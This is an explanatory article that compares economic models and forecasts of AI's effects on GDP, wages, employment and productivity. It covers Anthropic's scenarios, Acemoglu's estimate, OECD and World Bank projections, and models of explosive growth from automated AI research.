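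A smaller stock of capital could produce the same income if it consisted of computers, which lose value quickly and so must earn more per dollar invested. By Albrecht's figures for AI hardware, the stock might need to be worth less than half as much, though firms would have to replace it much more often. The model has only one kind of capital, so it can't account for this difference. But if AI became as capable and widely used by 2030 as the extreme scenario assumes, a fall in the average wage seems more likely than the 9.7 percent rise in the main results. GDP would also rise by less, since much of its gain comes from the same capital.

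Milder AI can also leave workers worse off. In one of the paper's cases, AI is as capable and widely used as in the substantial scenario. But it automates as much work and creates as few new tasks as in the extreme scenario, and workers have as much trouble moving to other work. With an elasticity of 1, GDP rises by 7.2 percent, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain.

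### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 through the polling company Morning Consult. They asked about AI, rather than for forecasts of GDP or unemployment, and converted the answers into inputs for the model.

For capability, respondents estimated when AI would do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from routine business emails to a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and all eight count as 95 percent of cognitive work. If a respondent expects AI to manage six of them by 2030, the estimated share of all human work that AI affects is 6/8 × 0.95 × 0.62, or 44 percent, which was also the median.

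The other conversions are similar:

- If someone expects people to use AI for 25 to 49 percent of what it can do, the diffusion share is 37 percent.
- A task that AI does alone counts as fully automated. One that AI mostly does while workers check it counts as half.
- If a task takes half as long with AI, the gain is the logarithm of 2, about 0.69.
- If a displaced worker needs six months to find a new occupation instead of the usual three, searching outside one's own group is half as effective as it normally is.

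For everything else, such as the supply of capital and the number of new tasks, the economists used the substantial scenario's values. They then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question about 2030. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent, very close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic's guide gives 10 percent and about 5 percent for the typical respondent, without explaining the difference. For the middle half of respondents, the modeled GDP gains ranged from 3 to 19 percent.

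This agreement only weakly supports the substantial scenario. The calculation used several of that scenario's values, and the public expects AI to be more capable than the scenario assumes but to automate less, two differences that offset each other by chance. The survey answers on productivity were also about how much time today's AI saves, but the model uses them for 2030.

The estimate of capability depends heavily on which survey question is used. When the survey asked employed people how much of their own working time would go to tasks AI could do by 2030, the median answer in cognitive occupations was 27 percent, compared with 71 percent from the list of eight tasks. With the lower figure, AI affects only about 17 percent of all human work, less than in the modest scenario. People may underestimate how much of their own job AI can do, but they know that job better than they know how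 small businesses or Nobel laureates work.

### What the reviewers objected to

Eighteen economists, including Acemoglu, Restrepo and David Autor, commented on an early draft. Anthropic didn't ask them to endorse the conclusions. Several said that AI might raise the return on capital, and several said that wages in the occupations AI affects most might diverge from wages elsewhere. These criticisms led Anthropic to add both effects to the model, and they account for much of what is interesting in the results.

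Reviewers also pointed out that the model doesn't follow individual workers. A laid-off software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, despite having no experience. According to studies the paper cites, workers displaced in past layoffs took pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent in their next jobs. The model therefore understates what displacement costs people. Korinek and colleagues say that future versions may distinguish workers by skill and time in the job.

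Some reviewers doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink. If software becomes much cheaper to write, companies might want so much more of it that they hire more programmers. The model's assumptions rule this out. With the elasticity of substitution set at 0.5, only half of any gain from augmentation goes into doing more of the same task, and the other half frees workers to leave. New tasks can at most replace the automated ones. Cognitive employment therefore has to fall in every scenario, however the other AI inputs change, so the paper's finding that it falls is not evidence against these reviewers.

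The model also leaves out demand. Reviewers wanted Anthropic to be clearer that the model excludes spending on new data centres. Nolan raises the opposite concern, that people who lose their jobs would spend less, causing further layoffs. The paper accepts that its model can't produce this feedback. In the extreme scenario, however, firms would be buying so many machines that too little saving seems a more likely problem than too little spending, at least until the building stopped.

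More than one reviewer thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of this effect "likely a lower bound" and include any gains from AI improving itself in the productivity gain they assume for each task. Anthropic replies to the open criticisms in general by saying that many are limitations of the current model and that it plans to address many in later versions. It also acknowledges the omission of catastrophic risk as a limitation.

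One reviewer, the economist Ben Moll, has bet $40,000 against growth as fast as in the extreme scenario. He wins if US GDP per person doesn't grow by 15 percent or more within a single year by the end of 2033, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Another doubter added $200,000 to his side, and three people bet a combined $60,000 against them. At those odds, betting on fast growth makes money on average only if the chance of it is above 20 percent. In the extreme scenario, those three would win by January 2030, almost four years before the deadline.

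Yet Moll does expect AI to have a considerable effect. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, but call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, only slightly below the substantial scenario's rate in 2030.

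## Why do other economists expect small or slow effects?

Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth is high for their profession. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that the median economist expects annual US growth of 2.5 percent in 2030. Acemoglu estimates that AI will contribute less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. He uses much the same kind of task model as Korinek and colleagues, but their results differ, mostly because they use different inputs and make different assumptions about how long firms take to change.

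### Acemoglu's multiplication

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which applies to economies where firms compete and already combine their inputs in the cheapest way. If one activity gets slightly cheaper, economy-wide TFP rises by that activity's share of GDP multiplied by the percentage cost saving. For example, if reviewing contracts makes up 1 percent of GDP and becomes 10 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.1 percent. The elasticity of substitution doesn't matter here, because firms had already arranged their inputs well and gain almost nothing by rearranging them.

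Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes. In the toy economy from earlier, with output 2 / (1/x + 1/z), each task starts with half of total income. If machines raise x by 10 percent, the theorem predicts that output rises by 4.9 percent, and it actually rises by 4.8 percent. If machines raise x tenfold, the theorem predicts that output more than triples, but it rises to only about 1.8 times its starting level. The theorem overestimates the effect of large changes when tasks are complements, because a task that gets very cheap also takes a smaller share of spending. So if Acemoglu's total is too low, Hulten's theorem is probably not the reason.

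Acemoglu's calculation for the next ten years has four inputs:

- AI can help with tasks that make up about 20 percent of the economy.
- Using AI pays off for 23 percent of those tasks. This figure comes from a study of computer vision, or software that interprets images.
- Where firms use AI, they save 27 percent of labour costs, the average of one experiment in customer support (14 percent) and one in writing (40 percent).
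- Labour accounts for about 53 percent of the cost of these tasks.

Multiplying them gives

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 = 0.0066

or 0.66 percent more TFP after ten years, about 0.07 percentage points a year. If firms add capital in proportion, GDP rises by about 1.1 percent (0.66 divided by labour's 60 percent share of income). Acemoglu thinks even this may be too much. The experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, with a clear measure of success, while much other work depends on context and has no such measure. Allowing for this lowers the TFP gain to 0.53 percent.

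The inputs to Anthropic's modest scenario multiply to almost the same TFP gain, 0.7 percent, but by 2030 instead of over ten years.

The next table replaces Acemoglu's inputs with those of Anthropic's extreme scenario. A productivity gain of 123 percent means that work takes 45 percent as long as before, which cuts labour costs by 55 percent.

| Input changed | Acemoglu's value | New value | TFP gain |
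|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.66% |
| Tasks AI can help with | 20% | 50% | 1.6% |
| Share of those tasks where firms use AI | 23% | 60% | 1.7% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 55% | 1.3% |
| All three | | | 8.7% |

None of the three changes alone raises the total to 2 percent, but together they multiply it by 13. The 23 percent could rise the most. If firms used AI for every task it could help with, the gain would be 2.9 percent, even without any improvement in what AI can do. This is the same gain as in Anthropic's substantial scenario.

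The 23 percent is also the least certain input, because the economics of installing cameras and training image software may differ from those of a chatbot. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), report that prices for using certain frontier models have dropped by more than 99 percent. That drop makes 23 percent look too low, unless most of the cost of using AI lies in reorganising work and checking the results.

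Acemoglu's estimate leaves out some possible gains. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins with the four ways he thinks AI could raise productivity: it can take over people's tasks, make people better at their remaining tasks, make machines better at work they already do, or create new tasks. His estimate counts only the first two. Omitting the third also made Korinek and Suh's fixed-capital wage curve too pessimistic.

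### Larger inputs, same method

Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, get much larger numbers from a similar calculation. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) puts AI's contribution to TFP growth at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. Its contribution to growth in labour productivity, or output per worker or hour, is higher, at 0.4 to 0.9 points, because firms also add capital when TFP rises. For the United States, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects gains for 65 industries and estimates that AI could raise TFP growth by as much as 0.9 points a year.

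In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) extended the method to seven large economies and built three scenarios for 2034. They count a firm as an adopter only if it uses AI regularly in its core business. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, with AI spreading as slowly as electricity did in one scenario, as fast as computers and the internet in another, and as fast as mobile phones in the third. Across the scenarios, between 30 and about 60 percent of American firms use AI in this way by 2034.

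AI can speed up 50 to 80 percent of tasks in fields such as finance and software, but only 10 to 30 percent in farming, mining and construction. It adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, but 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan, which have fewer firms in the most exposed industries and adopt AI more slowly.

The top of the American range is easy to reproduce roughly. Suppose AI can help with half of all tasks, 60 percent of firms use it, and it makes those tasks 30 percent more productive:

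0.50 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.09

The OECD estimate by Filippucci and colleagues amounts to 9 percent more TFP over ten years, nearly 14 times Acemoglu's figure. It uses a share of tasks 2.5 times as large and a rate of use 2.6 times as high. The remaining factor of about 2 comes mostly from which costs the productivity gain applies to, since the experiments behind the two estimates found similar gains, 30 percent and 27 percent. Acemoglu applies the gain only to labour costs, while Filippucci and colleagues apply it to all costs, because a worker who finishes sooner also frees the desk and the computer. Applying it to all costs seems right for an office worker with a laptop, but less so if the AI needs a lot of additional computing equipment.

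### What official institutions assume

The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) assumes a productivity gain instead of calculating one. Without AI, global total factor productivity grows by 0.8 percent a year. In the three AI scenarios, which run from 2026 to 2039, it grows by 1.4, 1.8 or 2.7 percent a year. The highest rate matches the best ten years of productivity growth on record in any economy. It would make the 2030s the strongest decade for global growth since the 1970s, while the lowest would leave global growth below its average in the 2000s. Because the upper limit of the scenarios comes from history, a government can't use them to see what would happen if AI's effects were unprecedented.

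The World Bank calls these scenarios upper-bound exercises because they assume equal gains in rich and poor countries. In mid-2025, low-income countries had less than 0.1 percent of the world's data-centre capacity, and only one in four people there used the internet in 2022.

The IMF note describes two five-year paths, which both assume that AI becomes able to do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks by the early 2030s. In the baseline path, regulation, public resistance, missing infrastructure and a lack of skills slow adoption. In "runaway diffusion", firms adopt AI quickly and displace many workers. About 50 IMF staff, economists and AI experts discussed both paths at a workshop in December 2025 but did not calculate growth rates. Korinek's research initiative co-organised the workshop, so the note is not fully independent of the scenario sets in earlier sections.

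In a separate analysis from January 2026, the IMF estimated that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to global growth in the medium term, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. The IMF also warned that if investors sharply lowered their expectations of AI profits, a market correction could cut growth by about 0.4 percentage points.

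American budget forecasters are more cautious. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects the adoption of generative AI by firms to raise annual TFP growth by 0.1 percentage points over the coming decade, not much more than Acemoglu does. Karger and colleagues also cite the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which projects a gain in GDP of 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075.

Effects this small would give little reason to redesign taxes. But former CBO director Douglas Elmendorf and the economists Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner have modelled the federal budget in four scenarios that range from broad productivity gains to large, permanent job losses. Elmendorf told The Center Square that there was no sign of Congress grappling with how AI would affect federal taxes and spending.

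| Source | What varies | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | How hard the tasks are to learn | 10 years | TFP 0.53–0.66% higher in total |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Adoption, AI software, country | To 2034 | Labour productivity growth 0.2–1.3 points a year higher |
| World Bank | TFP growth itself | 2026–2039 | Global TFP growth 0.6, 1.0 or 1.9 points a year higher |
| Barhoumi and colleagues | Speed of adoption | 5 years | No growth figures |
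| CBO | Nothing (a single projection) | 10 years | TFP growth 0.1 points a year higher |
| Karger and colleagues | AI capability in 2030 | 2030 and 2050 | US growth of 2.5% a year overall, 3.5% after rapid AI progress |

### Economists who expect powerful AI and ordinary growth

The survey in the last row ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with very accurate records, and 401 members of the public, according to the summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

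Participants read three descriptions of AI in 2030 and gave a probability for each. With slow progress, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. With moderate progress, it handles almost all of the jobs that take five days. With rapid progress, it outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their current cost and reliability. Economists on average gave moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Their combined 61 percent is close to the AI experts' 62 percent.

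METR's time horizons of up to 27 hours suggest that public models have already reached the survey's slow-progress scenario for 2030 in software, so the economists' probabilities may be out of date.

Their growth forecasts are harder to dismiss on those grounds. Asked to assume rapid AI progress, the median economist still expected growth of 3.5 percent in 2050, with an 80 percent chance that it would be between 1 and 7 percent. Labour force participation, the share of adults who work or look for work, would drop from 62.6 to 55 percent, and AI would cause about half of that drop, or about 10 million jobs.

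Karger and colleagues found that more of the spread in experts' long-run forecasts came from different views about what a given level of AI would do to the economy than from different views about how fast AI will improve. Better benchmarks alone would therefore not settle the dispute.

These forecasts are far below the growth rates in the scenario sets. Growth reaches 15.4 percent in Anthropic's extreme scenario, where AI affects only half of human work, and Korinek and Suh get 18 percent once machines can do everything. Delays can explain why rapid progress by 2030 would leave growth near normal that year, but they explain less about 2050, when firms would have had twenty years to adapt. A forecast of 3.5 percent for 2050 requires a more lasting obstacle, such as work that people refuse to hand over, shortages of energy or materials, or political upheaval. The economists mentioned several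 of these in their written comments, along with ageing populations and trade wars. Many also doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs.

### Reorganising a firm takes longer than buying software

Electricity is the usual example of delay. The World Bank estimates that it added around 0.9 percentage points a year to European productivity growth once firms used it widely, but widespread use took decades because firms had to redesign their factories and wait for power networks. Information technology spread faster and added about 0.5 points a year in the United States.

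Similarly, if an AI system halves the time a law firm takes to draft a contract but a partner still reviews every contract at the old pace, the firm won't finish many more of them. To gain more, it has to change who reviews what, how it charges clients and who it hires. Participants in the IMF workshop thought that unclear regulation, compliance costs, organisational inertia and distrust of the models held back adoption more than a lack of infrastructure. Managers may also avoid a system that works well on average if they would take the blame for its mistakes.

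Delays also arise when AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have to work with people and with each other. Suppose an insurance claim passes through twenty handovers, mistakes are independent and nobody catches them. If each handover goes right 95 percent of the time, only 36 percent of claims come out right. The share of correct claims rises to 82 percent if each handover goes right 99 percent of the time, and to 98 percent if each goes right 99.9 percent of the time.

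For an insurer to process at least nine in ten claims correctly without human checks, each handover in the process must work about 99.5 percent of the time. Below this coordination threshold, the insurer has to keep its checkers, so an improvement from 95 to 98 percent saves little money. Above it, the insurer can reorganise the whole process. AI could therefore improve for years with little effect on a firm's output before having a large one. National output would rise more smoothly because firms would cross their thresholds at different times.

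Other thresholds depend on how many firms take part. An AI agent that negotiates purchases with suppliers' agents is not much use until suppliers have agents too and both sides can check who authorised a deal and who pays if it goes wrong. Barhoumi and colleagues report that norms, trust and ways of resolving conflicts matter more in systems of many agents than small gains in intelligence do. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) treats the institutions such markets would need as an open question.

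This weakens the analogy with electricity somewhat. Delays from reorganisation suggest a long, gradual rise, but if the effects depend on crossing thresholds, slow effects so far may be a poor guide to the next few years.

### Are the estimates about 2023's AI?

The main objection to the small estimates is that they barely allow for improvement in AI. Both Acemoglu and Filippucci and colleagues use ratings of which tasks the language models of 2023 could speed up. The OECD's "expanded capabilities" scenarios add better software around those models but don't improve the models themselves. The experiments behind the cost savings are from about the same time. The results are therefore closer to an estimate of what 2023's AI would do after ten years of adoption than to a forecast for 2034.

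The objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on the input. In the OECD calculation, AI can already help with about half of tasks. If it could help with all the cognitive work in Anthropic's model, 62 percent of the total, the result would rise by only a quarter. Better AI would have to raise the gain per task or speed up adoption to make a large difference. Acemoglu's estimate could rise further, because all three of its main inputs are low.

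Defenders of the small estimates can reply that firms will adopt new abilities as slowly as they adopted the old ones. This is only partly right, because a firm that already uses an AI system can get a better model within days, without new contracts or training. But if the better model could replace a whole department instead of helping it, the firm would have to reorganise again.

The survey is a better defence because the economists who forecast 3.5 percent growth were explicitly told to assume AI far beyond that of 2023, so outdated ratings can't explain their forecast. But they relied on judgement and had no shared model that would show which bottleneck keeps growth so low.

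### What can the data from 2026 settle?

Korinek and colleagues say AI's muted effects so far could mean either that its effects will stay modest or that the economy is at the very start of a more extreme scenario. Economists can't yet tell which from the data, because the effects would be small so far in either case. In their starting values for mid-2026, AI does about 1.4 percent of human work and makes it 35 to 57 percent more productive. By their formula, this has raised TFP by only 0.25 to 0.4 percent in total, which is less than normal TFP growth adds in six months. Their scenarios also hardly diverge before 2028.

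Recent productivity figures are consistent with small or slow effects. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent…* that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range for annual growth over the past two years. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Luck cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure of total factor productivity that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. It grew 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Korinek and colleagues assume 1 percent growth even without AI, so factors unrelated to AI must affect this figure more than AI does.

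AI has had a clearer effect on spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (November 2026) estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. Most of the money goes to imports. Furman describes the evidence of productivity gains as "debatable and not large". The 0.3 percent estimate doesn't help in choosing between Anthropic's scenarios, because the model behind them leaves out spending on data centres.

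Studies of young workers have found larger effects, but they differ on the cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…*, August 2026). The gap was 13 percent in their 2025 study. The Banque de France found that firms in France have cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations, without a visible fall in total employment (*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, October 2026).

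Other evidence suggests a cause other than AI. Karger and colleagues describe a 2025 Danish study that found a similar decline among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI. Statistics Canada found that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, Head Topics, November 2026). A gap of 19 percent is also surprisingly large if AI does only 1.4 percent of all work. Either firms have concentrated their cuts on beginners, or much of the gap has another cause. Anthropic's model can't show whether cuts are concentrated this way because it doesn't distinguish workers by age.

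The labour share has fallen as well. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy…* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of national income in the third quarter, and that 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This measure excludes what the self-employed earn from their work, which is one reason it is lower than the 60 percent in the models. The share was drifting down long before generative AI, so a new low by itself is weak evidence. The speed of the fall will be more informative. The labour share falls by 0.6 percentage points by 2030 in the modest scenario and by nearly 15 in the extreme one, so a drop of 3 or 4 points in one year would be hard to reconcile with modest effects.

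## How fast could growth become if AI also does the research?

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the respondents who expected the fastest growth mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs. Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios reach 18 percent growth without breakthroughs, since productivity (A in their formulas) stays constant. If machines also did research, A would rise, and growth could keep accelerating instead of settling at a constant rate.

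### Ideas get harder to find

Economists describe research with an idea production function. Its usual form comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

Here A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive they make the economy; R is the research input; and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the stock grows.

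Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips on schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the American economy, they estimated β at 3.1, taking λ as 1. At that value, research has to grow by 3.1 percent a year for the stock of ideas to grow by 1 percent a year. If research stopped growing, the growth rate of ideas would fall to less than an eighth of its initial level by the time the stock of ideas had doubled.

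Human research grows slowly because it takes decades to raise and train a scientist. Machines that can do research remove this limit, since a richer economy can build more of them. Higher output funds more research, and the resulting ideas raise output again. Growth accelerates if this loop outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

### How much automation does an explosion take?

Korinek and Suh state the condition in their Proposition 11. Let Φ be the share of production tasks that machines can do, and Γ the share of research tasks. Growth explodes, meaning that output becomes infinite at a finite date, if

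Γ > β × (1 − Φ)

Suppose machines can do 80 percent of production tasks and 62 percent of research tasks, and technology improves by 1 percent. Output rises, households invest part of the increase, and capital eventually grows by 5 percent (1 percent divided by the 0.2 of production that still needs people). Since machines do 62 percent of research, 5 percent more capital means 3.1 percent more research. With β at 3.1, that improves technology by another 1 percent. If machines could do slightly more of the research, each round of improvement would be larger than the last.

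| Production tasks machines can do | Research tasks they must be able to do for growth to explode |
|---|---|
| 60% | Impossible (over 100%) |
| 70% | 93% |
| 80% | 62% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 95% | 16% |

Automating all research is not enough if machines can do less than about 68 percent of production. Trammell and Korinek's review of the literature similarly concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

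The proposition assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so no task is a bottleneck. In the two-task toy economy, a tenfold rise in one task would then multiply output by 3.2, compared with 1.8 at an elasticity of 0.5. Further increases in that task would raise output without limit.

Assuming an elasticity of 1 also changes what the percentages mean, because the labour share then equals the share of tasks that people do. An economy where capital receives 40 percent of income therefore counts as 40 percent automated, rather than 60.8 percent as in Korinek and Suh's main simulations. By this measure, the labour share would have to fall below about 32 percent before growth could explode, even with fully automated research. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the labour share is still 45 percent in 2030.

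Explosive growth would raise wages after a wage collapse, because the wage would then equal A, the level of technology. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, A would have to grow to 2.8 times its size to return the wage from 0.50 to its starting value of 1.40. In their simulation, output becomes infinite shortly after year 10. They add that scarce resources would probably slow both production and research eventually, but they don't combine scarcity with automated research in one model.

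### What past automation suggests about bottlenecks

Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) makes the opposite assumption about bottlenecks. It sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, which makes every task a weak link, so output can't grow much faster than the slowest-improving tasks. Jones also co-wrote Anthropic's 2026 scenarios.

In one of their calculations, some tasks become infinitely productive and everything else, including the amount of capital, stays the same. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity. The table applies this formula to software, which makes up about 2 percent of GDP, and to cognitive work, which they assume makes up a third.

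| Elasticity between tasks | GDP gain from infinitely productive software | GDP gain from infinitely productive cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.61 | 3% | 89% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti also try to measure how much past automation contributed to growth. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in several American industries and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years, a step they call "heroic". For private business as a whole, the estimated share of tasks that are automated rises from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. They infer that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. On this view, automating a task helps mainly because the task then improves at the speed of machines.

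Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of later TFP growth would have been lost. The tasks machines had not taken over would have been weak links, limiting the gains from better machines.

They then simulate a future in which automation produces ideas, which produce more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business, growth rises only from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be at constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income in the simulation then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

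The second simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the normal rate, so the real economy is already behind it. If growth departed from its past trend today, the explosion would come in the mid-2060s.

The historical estimates depend heavily on the pace of automation that ChatGPT reported. If the true pace was half that, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve in private business would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. That would remove most of the evidence that machines improve much faster than people, and the simulation results depend on that difference.

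A second weakness, which matters more for AI, is that the model assumes research involves the same mix of tasks as everything else, so machines can't automate research first. AI companies are trying to do that with their own research, and they may succeed early because the work is digital, much of it has clear measures of success, and they have plenty of data on how their staff do it.

### Models in which AI pays for its own improvement

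In GATE, a model by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, automation depends on investment. Part of each year's output pays for chips and for research into better hardware and algorithms, and the extra output from automation pays for more of both. Adjustment costs keep investment from rising suddenly. GATE is also an interactive simulator in which users choose the assumptions, so it produces a range of paths rather than a single forecast.

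Jones and Tonetti count GATE among the models in which automating production and research can make growth explode. This can happen in these models because, once machines can do every task, doubling the number of machines doubles output even without new ideas. Better ideas then raise the growth rate itself.

Before that point, the result depends heavily on the elasticity between tasks. GATE uses 0.61 and allows values up to 0.83, according to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). In the table above, raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.61 increases the gain from infinitely productive cognitive work from 19 to 89 percent. Models like these mostly take the elasticity from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across the economy, which are a weak guide to how easily one task replaces another.

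*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, including Korinek, 2026) divides research into several fields, where progress in one speeds up progress in others. For example, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research in every field. Growth explodes if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

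Links between fields can make growth accelerate even when no single field could do so alone. In an example with invented numbers, a 1 percent improvement in software leads, one round later, to a further 0.8 percent in software and 0.3 percent in chips, while a 1 percent improvement in chips leads to a further 0.8 percent in chips and 0.3 percent in software. With software alone, the gains shrink from 1 percent to 0.8 and then 0.64 percent. If both fields improve by 1 percent at once, each gains 1.1 percent in the next round and 1.21 percent in the one after. In general, growth accelerates when the dominant eigenvalue of the table of all such effects is above 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which the table multiplies improvements in the long run, and in the example it is 1.1.

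Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to recent trends in AI. In the simulation, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors. They find that this result still holds with bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough.

The six years do not contradict the 40 years in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, because the two periods start at different points. Jones and Tonetti's 40 years include time when machines are still taking over the last tasks. The six years begin when AI already does all software research, so the time needed to reach that point must be added to them.

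### What an infinite forecast means

Output can't become infinite, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field thinks it could. When a model gives an infinite value at some date, something the model leaves out must limit growth before then. The model may still be accurate for part of the period before that date, and growth during that part could be enormous.

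Ord also shows that this kind of forecast depends on how long each generation of AI takes to build the next. Suppose AI researchers need a year to build their successors, and each later generation needs half as long as the one before, so that infinitely many generations fit into two years. If no generation can take less than a month, only five are finished in that time, and capability stays finite however large the improvement in each.

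Growth could still be faster than exponential. If the first generation doubled AI's capability, the next quadrupled it and the one after multiplied it by eight, capability would eventually outgrow any constant rate but remain finite at every date. The usual equations exclude this possibility because they make the speed of progress proportional to a power of the current level, so any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date.

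Some parts of the loop are hard to shorten. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Further work after the main training takes less time, but nobody knows how much it can improve a model. Better chips need new factories, which take years to build. Loops that run through the wider economy are therefore much slower than loops inside an AI company, so a sudden acceleration would most likely start in software.

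### Does AI research need more researchers or more computers?

Better AI software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual test of whether this would lead to an explosion. The test compares how fast the quality of algorithms has grown with how fast the research that went into them has grown. If quality has grown faster, the returns to research are above 1. With returns of 1.2, for example, doubling the research makes software 2.3 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.3 times as many AI researchers and progress speeds up.

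Chan and colleagues, who include Korinek and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns in three areas of AI research. If returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed it down, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. Other estimates are lower, such as the 0.83 that Tadepalli lists for computer chess. The figure for the whole economy is 1/3.1, or 0.32. AI software progress might therefore accelerate on its own, but economy-wide research can't unless machines also do most of the production.

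The past is a poor guide to a software explosion in one respect, because AI companies have added researchers and computers at the same time, whereas in a software explosion the number of AIs doing research would multiply while the stock of chips barely changed. This matters because researchers use chips to run experiments. By one estimate, only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other training.

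The answer then depends on how easily researchers can make up for a lack of experiments. As in the toy economy, ten times as many researchers with the same computers would get 1.8 times as much done if the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computers is 0.5, and 4.3 times as much if it is 2.

The evidence doesn't settle which is closer to the truth. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing from changes in their relative price. If companies readily shift their spending towards whichever gets cheaper, the two are substitutes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, calls the findings inconclusive.

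How fast growth could become depends largely on how big experiments have to be. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software explosion can't happen if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. An explosion remains possible if researchers can learn what works from small experiments. Researchers can already predict some things about large models from small experiments, but some methods that work at a small scale fail at a large one.

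Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies measure how strong the loop is by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. As a much cheaper alternative, they suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computers or twice both. If doubling only the researchers would barely speed up progress, the loop is weak.

### How strong is the loop now?

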